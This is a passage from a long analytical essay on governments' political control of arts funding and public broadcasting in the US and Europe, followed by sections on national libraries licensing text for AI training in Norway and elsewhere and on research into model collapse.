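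In September 2025, William Smith, a federal judge appointed by George W. Bush, ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the law that created the Endowment (Rhode Island PBS's *Rhode Island Latino Arts Wins First Amendment Court Battle*). The government appealed. *Judges press NEA on 'gender ideology' grant penalty* (Schrader, 2026) describes a hearing in Boston on 7 October 2026, where the government's lawyer argued that the Endowment acts as a patron and turns most applicants down anyway. One judge replied that a five-point handicap for all Black applicants would be unlawful even if some of them still won grants. Another asked whether a president could list ten groups that voted against him and tell the Endowment to penalise their members. The lawyer said that would not be the government's position.

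The government also argues that choosing which art to fund is its own speech, so it may favor some views over others. Any funder needs preferences, and few people would want the Endowment to back a racist play because it was well written. But panels can judge such a play case by case, whereas the president's order applied one political objection to every application, whatever the quality of the work. The lawyer said the chair also rejects projects that promote racist or anti-democratic ideas, but admitted that the Endowment had never issued a notice about those.

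The American Civil Liberties Union, which is running the lawsuit, says some organisations have responded by scaling back projects that feature transgender characters or cast transgender actors. The ACLU has an interest in showing harm, and nobody can count the plays that theatres decided not to propose. But applicants have good reason to be careful, because the rule is vague. Judge Smith found that the Endowment had never explained what promoting gender ideology meant, and writers' organisations that supported the lawsuit made the same complaint in the National Coalition Against Censorship's *Clear as Mud* (2026). A theatre that cannot tell whether a nonbinary character would break the rule may cut the character, so a vague rule can suppress more work than a precise ban.

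In May 2026 the Endowment and more than 40 other agencies proposed a rule under which a senior official must ensure that grants "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". The president's budget request for 2027 would cut the Endowment from $207 million to $29 million. Veltman (2026) reports in *Patriotic art gets the spotlight as NEA funding shifts* that money is already moving towards patriotic work. The main example is an orchestral and video piece about the life of Ronald Reagan. An elected government can reasonably pay for some patriotic music, but it becomes a problem for artists when every other kind of project must also advance the president's priorities.

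### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities pays for historical research, books, archives and museum projects. A proposal goes to a panel of experts, then to staff, then to a council of 26 private citizens, and finally to the chair, who has followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about twenty years, could remember only a couple of grants being cancelled, both because the recipients had broken the terms. In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants at once, worth over $100 million.

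McMahon (2026), the judge in the resulting lawsuit, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, described how this happened. Endowment staff first rated existing grants by how closely they related to subjects that the president's orders opposed, such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). On 12 March they met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Trump had set up. Both men were in their twenties and had no experience of government or of judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

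Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He pasted each short description into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no and a brief reason. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a study of ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the study would give insight into Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities, and for research on China's persecution of the Uyghurs.

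McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons it was being asked for. The question invited this, since almost any work of history relates to some group of people, and the words "at all" let even a slight connection count. A careful prompt with a clear definition would have produced fewer absurd answers, but the cancellations would still have been unlawful, because the men were choosing grants by viewpoint and had no authority to cancel them.

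The Endowment's acting chair, Michael McDonald, asked Fox by email to spare the grants whose stated reasons showed no link to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the Endowment. McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. About 40 grants from the previous administration survived, mainly for editing the papers of figures such as George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

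Cavanaugh defended the cancellations as a way to cut the federal deficit from $2 trillion to close to zero, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). The grants came to about 0.005% of the deficit. The government's lawyers argued instead that a new administration may pursue its own priorities. It can do this when it awards new grants, but these recipients had already won theirs, and some had taken a year's unpaid leave from their universities as a condition of the funding.

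On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful because they punished viewpoints, they sorted grants by characteristics such as race and sex, and DOGE had no legal power to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not order it to pay at once (Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*). The government appealed on 6 July (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*), and the appeal appears to be still undecided.

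In autumn 2025 the White House fired most of the council that advises the Endowment on grants and kept only four members, all of whom Trump had appointed earlier, according to Reader Supported News' *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed*. Control of the council gives a government influence over which grants are made, so it has less need to cancel them later.

### The end of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting

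Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to stand between the government and American stations. It received about $525 million a year and passed most of the money to around 1,500 local radio and television stations, which chose their own programmes and bought many of them from the national networks NPR and PBS. Congress approved the money two years ahead, partly to protect stations from sudden political pressure. In July 2025 it took back the $1.1 billion it had approved for 2026 and 2027, with only two Republican senators voting against the cut.

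Supporters of the cut made two main arguments. Trump accused NPR and PBS of left-wing bias, and others said the state has no need to fund radio signals now that people have the internet. The best-known evidence of bias came from Uri Berliner, then a senior editor at NPR, who wrote in 2024 that he had found 87 registered Democrats and no Republicans among its editorial staff in Washington. Colleagues disputed his count, and even an accurate one would describe NPR's staff rather than its broadcasts. Nieman Reports' *How Will Public Media in the U.S. Survive?* contends that accusations of bias tend not to hold up under close review. Berliner also wrote that only 11% of NPR's listeners in 2023 called themselves conservative, down from 26% in 2011, a decline that is a problem for a publicly funded network whatever its cause.

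The bias argument was a poor justification for the cut, because most of the money went to local stations. The internet could not replace all of them either. KRZA is the only public radio station in Colorado's San Luis Valley, where many residents lack reliable internet access, and the next one is nearly three hours away, according to KQ2. KRZA has two employees and lost about half its budget. Commercial stations have little reason to step in, because they would earn too little from advertising in such areas.

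The cut also lacked strong public support. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 43% of Americans wanted federal funding for NPR and PBS to continue, 24% wanted it to end and the rest were unsure. But more Republicans wanted to end it than to keep it.

Some opponents of public media hold that no broadcaster can be independent of a government that pays it. Events in the months after the vote partly supported this view. The Corporation could have stayed open and waited for a friendlier Congress, but its board voted unanimously in December 2025 to dissolve it, and announced this on 5 January 2026 (Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026)). The board feared that the government might attach new content restrictions to any further money, according to Fox 13's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting formally dissolves after nearly 60 years*.

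Two scholars disagreed about the decision to close the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026). Rodney Benson of New York University thought it made sense to close the Corporation before the administration could take it over, and hoped that a later Congress would build a stronger one. Josh Shepperd of the University of Colorado called the closure catastrophic because it removed the legal channel through which Congress could resume funding. But he accepted that a new board could have taken over the Corporation, as Trump's appointees had taken over the agency that runs Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster.

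Most stations have survived the cut, but more than 500 people in public media lost their jobs in the first year, according to NPR's *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*. Only six PBS stations had closed or dropped PBS programmes by mid-2026, according to Cord Cutters News' *Just 6 PBS Stations Have Shut Down Or Dropped PBS Programming*. Arkansas PBS had planned to leave the network but stayed after raising enough money. Congress restored some aid to stations serving Native American tribes, and charities set up a temporary fund. These figures cover the period when donors were angriest about the cut. An earlier analysis predicted that about 15% of local stations might close within three years, and it is too early to say whether that was too pessimistic.

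The harm to a station depended largely on how much of its budget had come from the federal government. WFPL in Louisville, Kentucky, had received about 6% of its budget from the Corporation. It and its sister stations raised just under $400,000 in a single day, enough to cover the gap. KRZA could not do that because it was in a valley with few donors.

### The state as the only patron

The Soviet Union is an example of political control where artists had no donors or customers other than the state. In 1932 the Communist Party dissolved the country's independent writers' groups and replaced them with a single Union of Soviet Writers. Similar unions covered painters and composers. The state owned the publishing houses, and the union's Literary Fund gave members loans, holidays and help with housing, so a writer's home and income could both depend on membership.

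Expulsion could therefore punish writers without sending them to prison. The union expelled the poet Anna Akhmatova in 1946, after a party official denounced her work, and she lost her ration card. It expelled Boris Pasternak in 1958 for winning the Nobel Prize with *Doctor Zhivago*, a novel that no Soviet publisher would print, and publishers stopped giving him the translation work he lived on.

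Joseph Brodsky, a young poet in Leningrad, had never joined the Union of Soviet Writers. In 1964 a court tried him for "parasitism", meaning that he had no proper job, and the judge asked who had recognised him as a poet. The court did not accept his published translations as work and sentenced him to five years of labour in the far north. He served about eighteen months and later won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

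The union controlled who could make a living as a writer, but writers went on writing in secret, and readers typed out banned poems and passed them around. Film-makers and opera composers could not do the same, because their work needed studios, orchestras and halls that the state owned.

### How the safeguards performed

Laws and charters did not stop any of these governments for long. A fixed term did not protect the Slovak director-general once parliament had abolished his employer. In the United States, the 1965 Act did not keep DOGE out of the humanities endowment, though it later gave McMahon clear grounds to rule against DOGE. A legal duty helps most where judges are independent and the government obeys them. In December 2016 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled part of the new system for appointing broadcasting chiefs unconstitutional, but the government left the system in place.

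Courts are also slow. A historian whose research year was due to start in May 2025 had to wait until May 2026 for the trial judge's final ruling, and the appeal then began. Even plaintiffs who win may not receive their money. In August 2026 another appeals court blocked a mass freeze of environmental and other grants but held that judges could not force agencies to pay them out (Guillén (2026), *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). McMahon had earlier dismissed claims about closed offices and lost programmes at the humanities endowment, which the plaintiffs pursued in a separate appeal (ACLS (2026)). Judges can protect existing grants much more easily than they can protect the institutions that award new ones.

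Budgets set in advance fared little better. The American cut took back two full years of money (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025). In Slovakia, the law had fixed public broadcasting's income at 0.17% of national output from mid-2023, and Fico's government cut this to 0.12% within months, a fall of about 29%. A multi-year budget stops a minister from quietly threatening to withhold next year's money, since parliament has to vote in public to take it back, but it cannot stop a majority willing to hold that vote. An endowment is safer because the institution already has the money, but a government can pass a law to take that too, as the French state did with part of its film fund's reserves.

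Institutions with several sources of income were best protected. WFPL survived because 94% of its money came from elsewhere, and Wigmore Hall could refuse Arts Council England's conditions for a similar reason. This protection favours institutions with rich audiences, and it works only if the funders are politically separate. Five agencies that answer to one president offer no more protection than one. State and city governments, private foundations and listeners in different places are less likely to withdraw support at the same time.

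The European Media Freedom Act, which took full effect in August 2025, addresses several of these weaknesses. EU countries must appoint the heads of public broadcasters through open and fair procedures, may dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, and must provide adequate and predictable funding. Hungary sued to annul the Act, and in December 2025 the European Commission opened proceedings against Hungary for failing to comply. The Act came too late to be tested in Poland or by Slovakia's 2024 overhaul, and enforcement can take years. It also covers broadcasters but not arts councils, galleries or theatres, so it would not have applied to Šimkovičová's dismissals in August 2024.

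*BBC Charter Review*, by the campaign group British Broadcasting Challenge, proposes replacing the BBC's ten-year charters with a permanent one and creating two independent commissions, one to appoint the board and another to set the licence fee. A permanent charter would deprive ministers of the bargaining power they gain each time a charter is about to expire. But on its own it would leave them in control of the licence fee and several appointments, which matter every year. Permanent arrangements also protect whoever is in charge when they begin. In Hungary, for example, the arts academy is written into the constitution, and the nine-year terms on the Media Council were meant to last beyond the next election.

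The proposal for an appointments commission therefore matters more than the charter's length. If several bodies, such as the courts, the universities and the parliaments of the four UK nations, each appointed one commissioner, a government would need years to replace them all. Parliament could still abolish this arrangement with an ordinary law, but it would have to do so where voters could see it.

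### Capture when artists have little other income

Artists who can sell their work to the public can afford to offend a public funder. Suppose a playwright earns £30,000 a year, including £6,000 from grants, and a new rule halves her chance of a grant if she writes about a forbidden subject. Writing about it will cost her £3,000 on average, or 10% of her income. If automation takes most of her other work and grants now provide £24,000 of the £30,000, the same rule will cost her £12,000, or 40% of her income, which few people could afford to lose.

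Privately funded employers also give people who resign or are dismissed somewhere to work. Journalists who left TVP after 2015 could look for jobs at Poland's commercial broadcasters and newspapers, which continued to criticise the government. If machines had replaced most of the staff at those companies, resigning would have meant leaving the profession, and more journalists would probably have stayed and done as they were told.

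Governments have also needed people to carry out political control. Kurski had to replace the journalists who left, and the Hungarian editor had to tell a room full of staff what to do, which is how a recording got out. If a broadcaster uses software to write its scripts and voice its bulletins, its managers have fewer people to persuade and fewer witnesses. Funders also need fewer people now. In the humanities cancellations, two men used a spreadsheet and a chatbot to mark well over a thousand grants for cancellation in about three weeks, work that would once have required many experts, some of whom might have refused.

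Private funders can be just as controlling. Advertisers drop programmes that embarrass them, wealthy donors have political views, and an artist who lives on commissions from one company is in much the same position as one who lives on grants from one ministry. Abolishing public funding would therefore still leave some artists dependent on a single source, and it would give control to the remaining funders, which after automation might be a few very rich people and technology companies.

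A guaranteed income for artists, like Ireland's, is harder to use as a political tool than a grant for a particular play, because nobody judges the work and a lottery chooses the recipients. A hostile government could still end the scheme or change the definition of an artist, but it would have to do this to everyone at once, including artists who support the government, and could not quietly turn down one playwright.

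## Keeping the cultural record and supplying it to AI developers

When a government turns against a writer, her published books usually survive because libraries hold copies, but a play that nobody filmed or printed has no such protection. National libraries and archives decide, mostly through routine rules, which parts of a culture later generations can consult. Since about 2020, some have also used their collections to train AI models, which raises questions of consent and payment that legal deposit laws were not written to address.

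### From publication to the reading room

When a British publisher brings out a novel, the law requires it to send a copy to the British Library within a month, at its own expense. Five other libraries can each ask for a copy within a year. Library staff record the title, author and date of arrival, then shelve the book.

Since 2013 British deposit law has also covered e-books, online journals and websites. Libraries collect websites with a crawler, a program that starts from a list of addresses, saves a dated and timed copy of each page, and follows the links on it. The British libraries try to crawl every site they can tie to the United Kingdom about once a year.

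Older material has to be scanned. Staff photograph each page and software converts the picture into text, with more mistakes where the type is old or the paper has faded. Norway's National Library began scanning its whole collection in 2006. By 2024 it had digitised almost every book in Norwegian and around 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country, according to *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024).

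Access rules differ widely. In Britain, readers have to visit one of the six libraries to read a deposited e-book, and only one person in each library can open it at a time. In Norway, anyone with a Norwegian internet address can read most of the country's twentieth-century books online, under a 2012 agreement with Kopinor, which collects copying fees for Norwegian authors and publishers.

Readers can also lose access to a collection that is safe. Criminals attacked the British Library's computers in October 2023, and although the books were all still on the shelves, readers had no online catalogue until the following January. Some digital collections stayed unavailable for much longer.

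### What the record misses

About 70% of the feature films that American studios made in the silent era are lost, according to a 2013 study for the Library of Congress. The studios had no duty to keep them and little reason to, because silent films had stopped earning money. The BBC wiped many of its tapes from the 1960s and 1970s to reuse them, which is why dozens of early episodes of *Doctor Who* are missing.

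Live performance is harder to keep than film. A library may have the script of a play but no record of how the actors spoke it. The Victoria and Albert Museum in London has filmed selected stage productions since 1992, but most shows in most towns leave only a poster and a few reviews. Stories and songs passed on by word of mouth enter a collection only if somebody records them, so the languages that depend most on speech have the smallest written record.

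The Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer available ten years later. Web crawlers normally cannot get past newspaper paywalls, and they capture games, private groups and personalised video feeds poorly. The Norwegian library had to make separate agreements with two broadcasters and two newspaper groups to obtain material that it could not get in usable form through deposit.

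AI has made web archiving harder. Many site owners now tell crawlers to stay away because they do not want AI companies to train on their pages. They usually do this with a short text file that often does not distinguish between crawlers' purposes, so it can shut out a national library as well. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) calls for a standard that would let a site refuse AI developers and still admit archives.

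### Machine-written books in a deposit library

British legal deposit law applies to published works regardless of who or what wrote them, so a company that prints a chatbot's novel has to deposit a copy. American law puts the duty to deposit on the owner of the copyright or of the exclusive right to publish. A wholly machine-written text has no copyright, so the duty may not apply to it.

Few deposit libraries have said publicly how they plan to handle such books. Many of the books probably never reach them. Most are self-published e-books sold through Amazon, which does not require the ISBN that libraries use to track new titles, and their publishers may never have heard of legal deposit. Amazon has asked since 2023 whether a book contains AI-generated text, but it does not show readers the answer. The data format that publishers use to describe their books has a code for an AI contributor,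 but a library can pass this on only if the publisher fills it in.

Libraries will certainly receive books by established authors, but these raise a different problem. In autumn 2026 the newspaper *Aftenposten* ran several novels by Jørn Lier Horst, a bestselling Norwegian crime writer, through an AI detector, which flagged some of them to varying degrees. According to Gram (2026), in *Krimkongen skyter seg selv i foten*, Horst replied that he uses AI for research and for working on his language, much as he uses an editor. Even if the detector's scores are unreliable, his account shows that a library cannot sort new novels neatly into human-written and machine-written ones.

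Refusing AI-written books would be a mistake, because the library would have to detect them, and any human author it wrongly turned away would be missing from the record. Historians will also want to know what people were reading in 2026. Storage is no obstacle for e-books, since a 100,000-word novel takes up about 0.6 megabytes and a million of them would fit on one ordinary hard drive. A million printed novels would need about 25 kilometres of shelves.

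The more useful step would be to ask the publisher at deposit how the author used AI, and to keep the answer with the book. Some publishers would lie or not know, but the question is much easier to answer while the author is alive and remembers.

### Why dated human text is becoming more valuable

A library's arrival record is good evidence that a text existed by a certain date, because the library has no stake in the date and the author cannot change it later. Anything that reached a deposit library before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 was almost certainly made by people. Physicists similarly value steel made before the first nuclear tests because it contains less radioactive contamination.

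The best-known argument that developers need human-written text comes from a 2024 experiment by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first model's output, and repeated this several times. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare words and facts disappeared early because each model produced them slightly too seldom and the next model learned from its output.

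Developers do not train this way, however. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that the damage stays limited if each round of training adds machine text to the original human text instead of replacing it. Companies now deliberately train on large amounts of filtered synthetic text, and their models have kept improving. Human text will therefore not soon become indispensable for making models capable. It is more reliably useful as evidence of how people talk, what they find funny and what has happened recently, which a model cannot work out from its own output.

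Human-written text is becoming more expensive to find. If checking one text costs £20 and 80% of the texts on offer are human, a buyer spends £25 on checks for every human text found. If only 20% are human, the buyer spends £100. A collection that somebody has already checked saves the buyer that money, and the saving grows as machine text spreads.

A deposit library can confirm the date of a work newer than 2022, but not that a person wrote it. An arts council that has interviewed a novelist about her drafts could send the library its findings with the book, as evidence that she wrote it. Four hundred novels a year would come to only about 40 million words, compared with 36 billion, before any repetition, in Norway's latest training collection. The novels and findings would be more useful for studying how people write than for pretraining.

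### The Mímir experiment

Norway's National Library is the clearest case of a national library measuring the value of its collection for a language model and then paying for some of the material. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers and authors told the government that they wanted compensation if AI developers used their members' work. The culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence, and the library set up a project called Mímir with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

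De la Rosa and colleagues built two collections of text. The "base" collection had 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code, and books and newspapers that were free to use. The "extended" collection added to this 26 billion words from copyrighted books and newspapers. They also added more text in English and the other Scandinavian languages to keep the balance between languages, which brought the extended collection to 82 billion words.

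They then trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. Four were the core of the experiment. Two of these were trained from scratch, one on each collection. The other two started from Mistral 7B, a French company's model already trained mostly on English. All four had the same amount of training, which covered the smaller collection about three times or the larger one about twice.

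Nine more models started as copies of the one trained from scratch on the base collection, and each received extra training on one kind of copyrighted material, such as newspapers or fiction. The last four were the core models after post-training on nearly 5,000 instructions paired with good answers.

The team tested the models on 28 tasks in Norwegian, including translation, summaries, grammar, quizzes and questions about a passage. The table gives the average change in score compared with the model trained from scratch on the base collection.

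| Copyrighted material added | Average change |
|---|---|
| The full collection | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone seem to produce nearly the whole gain, but some of it may come from longer training. The model trained on the full collection had no more training than the base model, while the others had 10,000 steps beyond the original 64,000, about 16% more. None of the 17 models received the same extra training on ordinary web text, so it is unclear how much of the 6.37% gain came from the newspapers and how much from the additional steps.

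Training on fiction lowered the model's average score but made its writing more varied. Most of the tasks rewarded correct facts and grammar, and none tested whether a model could follow a plot or write a good scene. De la Rosa and colleagues call for tests that measure what fiction contributes. Until such tests exist, a scheme that paid authors according to benchmark scores would pay journalists but not novelists.

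The gain nearly disappeared in the models that started from Mistral 7B, and the researchers had not established whether the small remaining difference was more than chance. They suggest that the English-trained model may already have learned from so much text that more of any kind added little. Alternatively, its training data may already have included similar Norwegian material, which cannot be checked because its maker did not publish a list of that data. Post-training also narrowed the gap between the models with and without the copyrighted text.

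The team had intended to publish the base collection and its models, because the library's older agreements with publishers allowed redistribution for language technology. After seeing the results, some publishers demanded a new interpretation of those agreements, and the team could not publish the models as planned. It left out the disputed newspapers, about a billion words, and trained replacements that performed just as well. Each publisher's text was worth little by itself, which gives publishers a reason to bargain together.

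### Paying the newspapers

The library and Kopinor signed a deal in December 2025, and Kopinor published its text in *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026). The state pays 45 million kroner a year, a little over £3 million, and the sum rises with inflation. In return, the library may train language models on the text of Norwegian newspapers, but not their pictures, and may give the models away.

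The agreement protects publishers in several ways. They can withdraw their titles from future training, and every three months the library must delete any articles they have listed, for instance because of a libel. The library cannot give the newspaper texts to anyone else. An AI company that wanted them would need the publishers' permission, and the library could then help deliver the files. The library also cannot train models built specifically to provide news services.

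If the agreement ends, models that the library has already released stay in circulation. Noroozian and colleagues point out that, in general, once a developer has published a model for download, there is no effective way to remove what the copies learned from a particular text.

The first models, called Borealis, came out in May 2026. The National Library of Norway (2026) had used only a small amount of the newspaper material to train them, in about 10,000 exercises in writing headlines and introductions. It also released versions trained without those exercises, which scored slightly worse on some measures. The library expected a larger difference once it had used newspapers in pretraining.

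It launched models trained in that way on 10 August. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* describes them as the first to use copyrighted Norwegian newspaper text in both pretraining and post-training. The government's stated aims were to improve performance in modern Norwegian and respect copyright, and it wanted both public bodies and companies to use the results freely. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) reports that the models were trained on publicly funded supercomputers.

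The library publishes what went into the training collection, which few commercial developers do. NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, the library AI lab's description of one August model, lists about 36 billion words. The licensed newspapers account for 3.5 billion, or about a tenth. Two large collections of crawled web pages supply about two-thirds, and the newspaper agreement provides no payment for those pages.

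The same list shows that a public institution can do work a company might not bother with. Norwegian has two written standards, and Nynorsk, the less common one, made up only 3% of the words. The library raised that share to 23% by repeating each Nynorsk text ten times. Repetition helps a model learn a language, but it can't add stories that were never written down. Northern Sami, the most widely spoken of the Sami languages, had just 42 million words, about 0.1% of the total.

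The Borealis models are built on Gemma, a family of models that Google gives away. According to Nygård-Hansen (2026), in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, the library's IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, said at the launch that Norway had no chance otherwise. Nygård-Hansen welcomes the payment to newspapers and likes that he can run a model on his own laptop, but points out that the underlying model still came from an American company.

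That choice also weakens the case for the payment. Mímir found the clearest benefit in models trained from scratch and almost none in models built on one already trained on English, which is much closer to how the library builds Borealis. The best defence of the 45 million kroner is therefore that the state ought to ask and pay before it uses people's work, whether or not that work improves benchmark results.

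Some lawyers doubt that payment is always necessary. EU copyright law lets research bodies and others analyse works by computer without permission in certain cases. Viveca Still's *Licensing works for AI* (2026) examines whether Nordic rights organisations have been selling licences for uses that these exceptions already allow. Because it is unclear how far the exceptions cover generative AI, a licence provides legal certainty as well as text. A library that gives its models to businesses has a weaker case for relying on the exceptions than one that keeps them for research.

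The money reached journalists in small amounts. Kopinor included the 45 million in a record payout of 263 million kroner in September, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*. Greger (2026) reports in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* that newspapers keep half and, after setting money aside for freelancers and the national news agency, share the rest equally among the staff who write. A typical payment is 2,000 to 4,000 kroner, well under 1% of a year's salary, though a few people on small local papers may get nearly 10,000. The journalists' union preferred equal shares because measuring each person's contribution would have cost millions.

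### The book agreement without a budget

Kopinor and the library had also negotiated an agreement covering books, but the government's 2027 budget, presented on 7 October 2026, included no money for it. A week later Kopinor published an open complaint to the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, titled *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* ("Half done is not well done, Lubna!", 2026), asking how the government could abruptly stop its most important AI project for the Norwegian language. The leaders of the publishers' association and the non-fiction writers' union also signed it.

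The word "stop" overstates what happened. The complaint itself says that the second year of newspaper money was in the budget, and the library can go on training and releasing models. The government declined to extend the project to books. The budget was also a proposal that parliament can change, and the Labour government does not have a majority there. The newspaper agreement runs until at least the end of 2027, and the journalists' union and the newspaper owners both expect the state to renew it.

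Kopinor argues that books give a model things newspapers cannot, such as long connected arguments, specialist knowledge and a wider range of styles. This is plausible, and the finding about varied writing supports it a little. But the government could respond that non-fiction books raised scores half as much as newspapers did, and that fiction lowered them.

Books would probably also cost more. Mímir's copyrighted books came to 18 billion words, which would cost around 230 million kroner a year at the price per word that the state pays for the newspapers in the August collection. However, the parties may have agreed on something quite different.

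Commercial developers have meanwhile used some of these books without permission or payment. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* reports that researchers in Oslo found works by 27 Norwegian authors in Books3, a dataset of pirated books that Meta and others used for training. Nearly all the works were fiction, including 21 of the 47 volumes of Margit Sandemo's fantasy series about the Ice People. The Norwegian state did negotiate, but it currently may not train on Sandemo's books because it has not paid.

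### Harvard, Sweden and the BBC

In June 2025 Harvard's library released the text of about 983,000 books, mostly from scans that Google had made since 2006. OpenAI and Microsoft helped pay for the work. The books are out of copyright, so nobody had to ask the authors or pay them. Anyone could download the files, but the terms of the first release limited them to non-commercial use.

The collection's weakness is the age of its books, the largest group of which dates from the nineteenth century. A model trained mainly on them would learn little about living writers, who also earn no income from the collection. Even public-domain books are not always free to use. Noroozian and colleagues describe commercial companies that claim exclusive rights to use digitised copies for AI training.

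Sweden's national library trained a language model in 2020 on books, newspapers, government publications and internet forums. In 2025 it released a speech recognition model trained on about 50,000 hours of Swedish speech. The library relied on research exceptions in copyright law rather than buying a licence like Norway's. Anyone can use the models, but the texts stay in the library, where researchers can apply to work on them.

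Using legal deposit collections as AI training data is cheap and avoids years of negotiation. It also puts some strain on legal deposit, because publishers must hand over their books. Publishers who believe that deposit now means free training data have a reason to send only what the law requires, or to lobby for a weaker law. The Norwegian opt-out reduces that risk.

The BBC has kept its archive closed to AI developers. In 2023 it blocked the crawlers of OpenAI and of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose copies of the web many developers use, and in 2025 it threatened to sue the AI search company Perplexity. A plan commissioned by the British government and published in January 2025 proposed a collection of copyright-cleared cultural material that Britain could license around the world. It named the BBC and the British Library among the possible contributors.

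Clearing the copyright would be slow. Independent producers often hold the rights to what they made for the BBC, and many writers, actors and musicians have contracts that entitle them to more money when somebody reuses their work.

| Supplier | Consent | Payment | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's newspapers | Collective agreement, with a right to withdraw | 45 million kroner a year from the state | Models free to use, with limits; texts closed |
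| Harvard's old books | Not needed | Nothing to authors; AI companies help to fund the project | Texts free to download, at first for non-commercial use |
| Sweden's national library | Legal exceptions for research | No licence fee | Models free to use; texts closed |
| BBC archive | Would need agreement from many rights-holders | Would come from AI companies | Closed |

Keeping collections open also costs money. According to Noroozian and colleagues, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that crawlers caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. Publishing a whole collection as a single download, as Harvard did, should be cheaper than letting hundreds of programs fetch it page by page.

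Models can be only partly open when publishers want protection. Under the licence, Borealis users may not try to extract the original articles or run a service that replaces the newspapers. The National Library of Norway (2026) accepts that the licence is therefore not open source, although businesses can use the models.

The four suppliers would also reach different users. Any developer can learn from Harvard's books, while Norway's newspapers go only into the library's own models and whatever other people build from them. The page for the August preview model showed 293 downloads in a month, though smaller versions may be more popular. The systems that hundreds of millions of people use come from companies that have no right to the library's newspaper files. A government that wanted its country's writing to reach those systems would have to license it to the companies or publish it for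 everyone, and living authors have reason to resist publication for everyone unless somebody pays them.

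## What AI models learn from human culture

The Mímir tests measured how much newspapers and books improved a model's Norwegian, but not whether the model picked up any values from them. A government that pays writers partly to influence later AI systems is betting that models will still need human text, and that the text will affect both how they behave and how well they write. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people use.

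### Variation, transmission and selection

*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes culture as evolving through three processes. New ideas and styles appear (variation), people learn them from one another (transmission), and some spread while others die out (selection). The printing press, for example, changed transmission in Europe, and AI now takes part in all three processes.

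AI can add new variation to human culture. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, partly with a move that it estimated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Professional players' decisions had improved very little between 1950 and the match, but they improved sharply afterwards. Some of the players' new moves were neither traditional nor copied from the program. But AlphaGo had learned partly by playing against itself, with a clear win or loss to learn from in each game. Language models learn mostly by imitating text, and poems can't be scored that way.

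Chatbots also transmit culture when they explain it to people, and recommendation software selects much of the culture people encounter. The best-known fear about AI and culture is that culture will become less varied as it passes from one model to the next, if each copy loses something and nobody restores it.

### Model collapse

Suppose a model learns the word frequencies of a collection of M words perfectly, then generates a new collection of the same size. The chance that a word that occurred once in the original is missing from the new collection is (1 − 1/M)^M, or about 37%. For a word that occurred ten times, the chance is less than one in 20,000. A model trained only on the new collection can never recover the missing words, and more can be lost each time the process repeats.

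*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) named this process "model collapse". A model first loses rare material, and later its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. The jackrabbits described earlier came from this paper. In a less well-known version of the experiment, each new model's training data included a random 10% of the original human data, and performance fell only slightly.

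Keeping all the old data works better still. Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed the simplest case, fitting straight-line relationships to data, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, the error after n rounds is n times the original. If each round's output is instead added to the human data and all earlier output, the error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the original, a multiple that never exceeds 1.65. After ten rounds, the multiple is 10 with the first method and about 1.55 with the second, because the accumulated data dilutes each new mistake. Training on ever more synthetic data without the human data slows the growth of the error but does not stop it.

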